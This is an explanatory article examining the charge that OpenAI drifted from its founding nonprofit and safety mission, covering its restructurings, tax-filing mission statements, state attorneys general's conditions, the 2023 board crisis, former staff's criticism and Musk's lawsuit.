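# Mission drift at OpenAI: the charge that it left its founding nonprofit and safety commitments

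## What mission drift means, and how OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it took in its first investors through a subsidiary that capped their profits. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and owned about a quarter of its shares at the time of the change. OpenAI says its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

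Critics, former employees and litigants, including co-founder Elon Musk, say OpenAI has abandoned its purpose. People who study nonprofits call this mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its stated purpose, usually under financial pressure. It can happen whether or not anyone rewrites that purpose.

### How organisations drift

Most research on drift concerns social enterprises, which pursue a social purpose by selling something. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, call them hybrids, part charity and part business. A hybrid must account for both its social and its financial performance, and it answers to several groups that want different things from it. In an integrated hybrid, the same activity earns money and serves the social purpose, as when a lender to the poor collects interest from the people it exists to help. A differentiated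 hybrid separates the two, as when a shop's profits pay for a shelter. Wolf and Mair (2019) call preventing drift a principal challenge in governing such organisations.

Mission drift starts when the people who pay an organisation are not the people it is meant to serve. Unhappy customers and investors can complain to managers and take their money elsewhere, but beneficiaries who pay nothing don't have that leverage. A manager who has to meet the payroll will reasonably favour the project the payers want, hire staff for it, and judge the next project by whether it brings in similar money, so the organisation can drift without any single decision to abandon its purpose.

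Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, names heavy dependence on one provider of resources as a cause of mission drift. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, argue that members of a dependent organisation turn their attention to serving whoever controls most of the money it might get. They also predict that organisations with plenty of spare money drift from their core business, because nothing forces them to choose. They based both propositions on earlier research and did not test them on data.

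The idea had appeared in AI governance research by 2023. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warned that new investors who care more about profit could gradually pull an AI company away from safety and ethics. As an example of such fundraising, they cited the $10 billion that OpenAI had reportedly just raised from Microsoft.

Some changes only look like drift from outside. An organisation can revise its mission openly, as Facebook did when it announced a new mission statement after criticism of its effects on society. An announced change is easier to challenge than one nobody admits to. But a new statement can also make official a drift that has already happened, so rewriting the mission does not clear an organisation of the charge. An organisation can also change its methods while keeping its mission. A food charity that stops collecting tins and starts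 buying wholesale changes nearly all of its work but still feeds the same people. Grimes and colleagues stress that departing from old habits can help an organisation survive. They treat drift as a judgement outsiders make, partly about whether the organisation is still true to itself and partly about whether it is keeping up with the world.

When OpenAI (2024) explained why it had rephrased its mission and taken on investors, it wrote that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Much of the dispute is about whether those changes did serve the same goal.

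### A measured case: microfinance

To tell a change of means from drift, one has to find out whom the organisation actually serves. Researchers have tried to do this for microfinance, which lends very small sums to very poor people. Microfinance lenders have gone through conversions too. In 1992 a Bolivian nonprofit lender, PRODEM, became the shareholder-owned Banco Sol. Mexico's Banco Compartamos later listed on the stock market, making $450 million for a handful of people. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, accused several lenders of drift.

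Researchers can't tell from a lender's books how poor its borrowers are, so they usually use average loan size as a proxy. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a handbook chapter on drift, assume that smaller loans suggest poorer clients. Lenders are tempted to lend larger amounts to fewer poor people because small loans can cost more to administer than they earn. Suppose a lender earns a margin of 20% and spends $40 administering each loan, whatever its size. It loses $20 on a $100 loan and makes $160 on a $1,000 loan.

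In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) examined rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008 and found that the industry as a whole had not drifted away from serving the poor. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, and lenders did not make larger loans as they aged, even though income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs of reaching the poor, had grown, but the emphasis on women had weakened.

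Mersland and Strøm found that average loan size rose with profit per client, and even more strongly with cost per client. They concluded that pursuing profit does push a lender towards better-off clients, but that lower costs can cancel this effect.

I would not lean on that result too hard.

*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which covered 600 lenders in 84 countries, found signs of drift among those that were commercialising rapidly, whose average loans grew as their clientele changed. An industry-wide average can hide a group like that. Average loan size is also a weak proxy for drift. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* points out that lenders keep first loans small because they do not yet trust the borrower, so the average can rise just because clients stay and repay. Mersland and Strøm also left to later work the lenders that had converted from nonprofit to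 for-profit, which are the most like OpenAI.

No measure of OpenAI's mission drift is as good as loan size, because nobody can count how well it serves "all of humanity." The evidence has to be less direct. Changes in who controlled OpenAI and who stood to make money from it are the easiest to check and put dates on.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

| Structure | Who controlled it | Who could profit | Capital need OpenAI cited |
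|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, December 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Nobody | None beyond donations |
| Capped-profit company, March 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | Billions of dollars |
| Plan of December 2024, later dropped | The new PBC itself | All shareholders, with no cap | More than it had imagined |
| PBC, October 2025 | The nonprofit, which appoints the directors | All shareholders, with no cap, the nonprofit among them | Hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions |

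At its launch, OpenAI (2015) said it would pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It chose the nonprofit form to avoid the financial pressure that causes drift, so that its researchers could concentrate on doing good. It had no products or revenue and relied on gifts. By OpenAI's later account, donors gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google added computing credits and discounts.

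The founders had assumed that progress would depend more on researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. They changed their minds, and by 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, far more than they could raise in donations. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed in writing that the company's duty to the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

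The cap limited each investor's return. For the first round, OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. If a $10 million stake grew 1,000-fold to $10 billion, the investor would collect $1 billion and the nonprofit $9 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $10 billion, and the nonprofit would gain only through any shares it held itself. If the stake grew only 50-fold, the return would be below the cap and the investor would keep the full $500 million.

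TechCrunch objected at the time that a $10 million investment had to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. That objection is fair for the first round, but OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. If the same $10 million stake returned $10 billion under a cap of five, the investor would receive $50 million and the nonprofit $9.95 billion.

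The new investors soon affected OpenAI's work. In March 2019 OpenAI said that its day-to-day work would not change and that it was concentrating on new technology, "not commercial products". In July, as Fortune (2019) reported, Microsoft said it would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, saw no contradiction, because OpenAI could refuse any licence that went against the mission. Then in 2020 OpenAI built its first product. OpenAI says it had to show that it could earn revenue before reaching AGI in order to raise more capital. By that account, the need for capital led OpenAI to build a product, which is how mission drift works, or at least how it starts. OpenAI adds that the product taught it about safety in the real world and began to deliver the benefits it had promised. If so, the work that helped it raise money also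 served the mission.

*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025), citing the New York Times, describes a late-2024 funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion and required it to become a for-profit business within two years, or the investment would turn into debt. That December OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors wanted conventional equity at the scale of capital it now needed. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, although in 2019 it had presented much the same feature as a safeguard.

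Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes the aim of the restructuring as separating the company from the nonprofit that controlled it, whose board had briefly removed Altman in November 2023. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would instead keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He estimated that serving everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions.

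Investors accepted the compromise. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. He also said that the Japanese investor SoftBank stood by its commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). This weakens the December case considerably. OpenAI may have dropped the cap because it needed capital, but that need did not require ending nonprofit control, since investors kept funding the company after it decided to keep that control.

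OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, under conditions it had agreed with the two attorneys general. At closing, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

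The Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint directors rather than through its shares. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the conversion, notes that only the Foundation can appoint directors but others can also dismiss them. When the conversion closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and one of them was due to leave it within a year. Most of the people who oversee the company for the nonprofit therefore also run it for the shareholders.

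Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money from the change depends on how well OpenAI does. Under the cap, it received nothing from an investor's stake until that investor had reached the limit, and everything afterwards. It now holds 26% of the shares, so it gains 26 cents from each dollar of growth, starting with the first, though later share sales will dilute that. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, the nonprofit may well end up with more money than it would have under the cap.

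The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI succeeded. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. Shareholders other than the nonprofit now own 74% of any such surplus. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but OpenAI says only that the extra equity would be "significant". OpenAI did warn in 2019 that it might update the structure as the world changed. But it had presented the cap as a way of sharing the gains from AGI, and sharing those gains was part of its mission as it then described it, so removing the cap is hard to class as only a change of means.

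OpenAI has continued to seek capital. In June 2026 it said it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock market listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided on the timing. A listing would add public shareholders to the people whose money the company depends on.

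## What OpenAI's founding texts and legal agreements say

Whether OpenAI broke a promise by removing the cap or making its other changes depends on what it had promised. It made its early commitments in three documents that differ a good deal: a certificate of incorporation dated 8 December 2015, a launch post three days later, and the Charter of April 2018.

### The promises of 2015 and 2018

The certificate of incorporation has the most legal force but makes the fewest promises, and it mentions neither AGI nor safety. A copy appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and said the technology would benefit the public. It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It ruled out private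 gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to these purposes. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another charity or to a government.

In its launch post, OpenAI went further on openness. It wrote that it aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post on the day it came out, and in that copy OpenAI wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely", which was the post's only limit on sharing. Today's copy therefore makes the founding promise look more open than it was, and OpenAI's later secrecy look like a bigger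 departure.

OpenAI publicly revised much of this in its 2018 Charter. It still counted publishing most of its research among its contributions, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce it. It dropped the phrase about financial return, now expected to need "substantial resources", and undertook to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It said it owed its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, using the legal term for an obligation to act in someone else's interest. It also committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe.

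The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this stop-and-assist commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

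A rival with a 60% chance of building AGI within two years would meet the typical trigger, but OpenAI would still have to judge the rival's values and safety and agree terms with it. The Charter gives nobody outside OpenAI a say in those judgements, so OpenAI could avoid acting on the promise without openly breaking it. Still, the Charter makes clear that OpenAI's mission was not to be first to build AGI. Greg Brockman said in 2019, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

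Critics date the start of the drift differently depending on which promise matters most to them. Those who care most about openness can date it to 2018, when OpenAI announced that it would publish less, while those who care about nonprofit status or freedom from investors will pick 2019, when it created a capped-profit company. In an April 2025 open letter, a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees focused on safety under nonprofit control (Not For Private Gain, 2025). The coalition accepted the capped-profit structure because it kept profit secondary to the mission, but objected to the December 2024 plan. Musk has sued based on his own reading of the founding promises.

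These standards can conflict, because a laboratory that withholds a dangerous model meets the standard of safety but not that of openness. OpenAI's original condition on sharing and its 2018 warning about publishing both put safety first, so openness is the weakest basis for the charge.

### The mission line in the tax filings

American charities must briefly describe their mission on Form 990, a public tax return they file every year. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. He notes that the tax authority can use them to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

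| Tax years | Main aim | Safety | Financial return | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained" by it | Openly share plans and capabilities |
| 2018–2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No mention |
| 2020 | Same, without "as a whole" | Unchanged | Unchanged | No mention |
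| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and deploy "safe AI technology" itself | Unchanged | No mention |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | As in 2021, plus "safely" | Unchanged | No mention |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Every mission line in OpenAI's tax filings before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form, but not always with the word "safely". OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 has "safe AI technology" instead. "Safely" first appeared in the 2022 form and was still in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), which covers 2023. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, an article for Fortune, Gioino (2026) wrongly reported that all of these filings had included "safely", although the article's own year-by-year list shows otherwise.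 The list also shows six versions of the mission, which makes five changes rather than six.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University and co-author of the 2014 study of hybrids, noticed the deletion. He concludes in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that OpenAI is signalling that profit now ranks above the safety of its products. He also worries that if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

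The wording is poor evidence for a new ranking, because it was not new. Apart from leaving out the definition of AGI, it matches the mission sentence in the Charter, which OpenAI published in 2018, before it had any investors. Not For Private Gain quotes the same words from articles of incorporation that OpenAI amended in April 2020, so they were already its legal purpose more than five years before Altman signed the 2024 form in November 2025. Further down that form, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI's account of the year's work still refers to building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

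Ebrahim's worry about accountability is better supported. In the Charter, the mission sentence is followed by a promise to attempt "safe and beneficial AGI" and a principle on safety. The tax form has only the mission sentence. The capped-profit company's operating agreement, a more important document that bound its investors and staff, defined the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed" and benefits everyone. The company that replaced it has the nonprofit's shorter mission, which omits the word "safe".

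The other deletion is easier to interpret. OpenAI still called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" on its forms for 2019 to 2023, though it had moved away from that promise in 2019 and had investors to repay in all five years. Removing the phrase made the form more accurate.

In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI said it had had the same mission since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. The certificate its founders filed contains no such sentence, though it may be a fair summary of what they wanted.

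### How the restructuring changed duties and powers

Legal duties matter more than mission statements because someone can enforce them. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that these features of OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission: control by the nonprofit, directors' duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. His list is a fair standard for judging the restructuring because OpenAI was already selling products and had billions of dollars from Microsoft when he gave it.

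| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Public benefit corporation, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Mission before profit in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance of interests elsewhere |
| Investors' profit | Capped | Uncapped |
| Choice of leaders | Nonprofit's board, through a manager it wholly owned | Foundation alone appoints directors; it or a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove them |
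| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No reservation, only the Foundation's general powers |
| Stop-and-assist | In the Charter, which ranked above profit | In the Charter, but not in the company's certificate |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's board | Attorneys general, through the Foundation and their agreements; large shareholders |

The first row shows the biggest loss. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The directors of a Delaware PBC must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and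 its Charitable Purpose* that directors may choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed them.

If a PBC's directors were asked to spend $1 billion a year on free AI tutoring in poor countries, they could approve the proposal as a public benefit or reject it to protect returns, and either choice could be a lawful balance. Under the old agreement, directors could reject it only for a reason connected to the mission, such as that the money would do more good elsewhere.

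Hardly anyone can challenge that balance. Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a second letter, in May, that only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a PBC's public benefit. The coalition knew of no reported case of anyone doing so, though Delaware's law was by then more than a decade old. The Foundation's 26% stake is clearly large enough, but the other large shareholders mostly hold their shares to make money. Members of the public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, cannot sue.

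The right to appoint directors doesn't solve the problem by itself either. If the Foundation dismissed a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty to balance competing interests and, given the same facts, might have to make the same decision. The coalition therefore asked the attorneys general to have the old priority of mission over profit written into the new company's certificate, and it got this for one class of decisions.

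The nonprofit also lost its claim on AGI. The earlier contract excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. That exclusion no longer applies. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 deal, only Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models expire early, once AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first.

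### The attorneys general's conditions

Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's jurisdiction comes from the charitable assets OpenAI holds there. In a May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) repeated its promise of nonprofit control and said that the company would share the nonprofit's mission.

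The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October turned those assurances into obligations. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety-related actions. It can halt a model's release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.

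The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell the business. These rights depend on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board can give up. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.

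Delaware's terms, set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), largely match California's but differ on the Charter. California's memorandum obliges the company to publish the Charter, described as the principles the company will use. Delaware lists using those principles as a separate commitment. The stop-and-assist commitment therefore survived the restructuring, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition notes that the Charter would have to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding, and it is not.

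In a later set of principles for OpenAI, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise to step aside for a rival. He wrote only that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes too far, because Altman did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Still, if OpenAI expected to honour the promise, it would have had good reason to repeat it in the new principles.

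The safety rule's scope is unclear because the memorandum counts all the committee's decisions as safety and security issues but does not otherwise define the term. Directors can consider the revenue they would lose by delaying a rushed launch if they treat it as a commercial question, but cannot if they treat it as a safety question. Lobbying against an AI safety law could affect safety as much as any launch, and the coalition regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover it.

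Other shareholders also have some leverage over the board. Directors can be removed by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the holders of the other 74% would need about nine-tenths of their shares to be voted for removal. If later share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, that fraction would fall to about five-sixths. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so other shareholders could use this power to pressure directors but not to take over the board.

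California's own power is mostly to monitor OpenAI and to sue. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a material cut in the Foundation's special rights. The memorandum gives the attorney general no explicit veto over these changes, but the state could go to court if the Foundation's directors breached their duty to the mission or if OpenAI broke the agreement.

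### Was it a good bargain?

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also a substantial improvement on the first plan. Both judgements fit the terms. The first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with a minority shareholder's powers and a charitable programme, and the attorneys general with almost no power over the business. The final terms give the nonprofit a say over safety and board membership. But compared with the structure Altman praised in 2023, the profit cap and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI are gone, and the nonprofit's control and the duty to the mission are weaker. Only the requirement for a majority of independent directors survives more or less intact, and the company's own board decides who counts as independent.

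The coalition also found a new conflict of interest in the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. A nonprofit that could gain from fast growth may be slower to halt a release.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California defended the deal by comparing it with OpenAI's first proposal. Delaware's Kathy Jennings said that the two offices had prompted OpenAI to abandon its plan to remove the nonprofit from oversight. She had hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, and argued that the commitments put safety first while letting OpenAI keep innovating. California's Rob Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. He also secured OpenAI's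 promise to stay in California.

This is a good case against the first plan, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed to weaken the 2019 duties. Regulators have asked for more in the past. Ebrahim recalls that when the Californian health insurer Health Net converted to a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI needed far more new capital than an insurer, which may justify a smaller stake for the Foundation. That need seems a weaker reason to let directors put profit before the mission outside safety decisions.

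One critic, Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 suggests that he overstated the case. The texts show that OpenAI once had to put its mission before profit in every decision and now has to do so only in some, but they cannot show whether its directors did so under the old rules or will under the new ones. If the Safety and Security Committee never halts a release, the models may have been safe enough, or the committee may have been unwilling to stop them.

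## What insiders and the courts have said

OpenAI's nonprofit board tested its control of the company once, in November 2023. On the 17th, four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned five days later, and three of the four left the board.

### Why the board lost

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning, and investors had no vote, so the board had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman. But the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff. The company had roughly 770 employees, and 745 of them signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, signed the letter and apologised for his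 part in the dismissal.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for public companies that shed their social commitments. In their account, a bidder who plans to run a company less scrupulously can offer its shareholders more money. Each small shareholder accepts because one vote hardly affects the result, and managers who want to keep their jobs prioritize profit before any bidder appears. OpenAI had no such shareholders. The note argues that the pressure on OpenAI to prioritize profit came instead from "superstakeholders", essential employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits.

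Employees paid in shares gain more from a risky success than employees on a salary, who mostly want their employer to survive. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so an employee with $1 million of shares at the old price could sell them for about $2.8 million. While Altman was out, investors were withdrawing from employee share sales and considering valuing the shares at zero.

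The note acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or because the directors barely explained themselves, and it would have looked the same either way. The note's point about leverage holds whatever their motives. The staff and Microsoft could have emptied the company within days, and no bylaw could have stopped them. The restructuring did not change that, since employees still own shares and can leave.

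The competing account is that the directors removed Sam Altman over his honesty and management, and that the mission had little to do with it. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that two executives had accused him of psychological abuse. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report of the investigation.

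These accounts overlap. Toner also said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and directors who can't trust such reports can't hold a company to a safety mission. But the directors' public statements don't show that they fired him for abandoning the mission. The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI had drifted from its mission by 2023. It more strongly suggests that the board would have struggled to stop such a drift.

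Some scholars think the board had too much power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard criticise arrangements that let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. They say the only earlier experiment with such an arrangement, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, harmed investors and also set back the mission. The events of November 2023 partly fit their warning, because the directors put investors' money at risk and ended up with less influence over OpenAI than before.

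### What former employees could see

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

In April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They said OpenAI's leaders had told staff that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and had used it to recruit them. In a sworn declaration, one of the twelve, Todor Markov, called the Charter a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company, and described Altman as "a person of low integrity".

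These people were well placed to know what managers promised them and which teams got resources. Leike's complaint about computing power is the most useful evidence here, because he ran the team that was asking for it. Markov's word "smokescreen" is a claim about what OpenAI's leaders intended, which most employees could only infer. The brief also opposed the December 2024 plan, and less than a month after the brief, OpenAI dropped the worst part of that plan, which was to end nonprofit control.

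People who resign are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay, and some have since joined competitors, as Leike and Markov did when they went to Anthropic. Counting critics among former staff therefore overstates how widely staff shared their view. But until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, so some critics probably kept quiet. The 745 signatures for Altman are also biased evidence, since most signers stood to gain from his return.

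### Musk's case, from complaint to trial

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed another in federal court in August. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business for themselves and Microsoft. By November he and his co-plaintiffs, including his AI company xAI, were making 26 claims.

Musk's claim closest to mission drift was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. To prove that such a trust existed, Musk had to show that he gave his money for a specific purpose, rather than for OpenAI to use as it saw fit.

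Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California to block the conversion while the case went on. She refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A plaintiff must normally show that he is likely to win to get a preliminary injunction, and she called it a "toss-up" whether a trust existed. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive", but no contract or gift document set out any terms. She wrote that if there was a trust, the remaining tests would favour Musk, because using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does irreparable harm. She offered him an early trial.

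In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford said he took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust". That is a fair reading, but it does not mean she found that a trust exists.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that no trust existed and that Musk had no right to enforce one. She refused in January 2026, in a ruling that FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that a donor can sue to enforce the purpose of a gift, relying partly on a case in which a donor sued over a professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles, had not filled on the agreed terms. If other courts follow her ruling, donors will not have to rely on an attorney general to enforce the purpose of their gifts.

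Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left three claims for the jury.

| Claim | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of duty | Microsoft | Failed along with the charitable trust claim |
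| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | Musk withdrew them in April 2026 |
| Antitrust and related claims | OpenAI and Microsoft | Held back for a possible second phase |

### The evidence on both sides

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, as the founders argued over whether to create a for-profit company, Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to the nonprofit. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and Brockman gave a similar assurance. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Brockman wrote that November that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with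 a social purpose. He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him and, days later, that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers said a jury could read the notes as showing an intention to deceive. One could also read them as showing a man worried about making a promise he might break. OpenAI did not form its capped-profit company until 16 months later. The notes do show that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth while OpenAI was still a charity with no investors.

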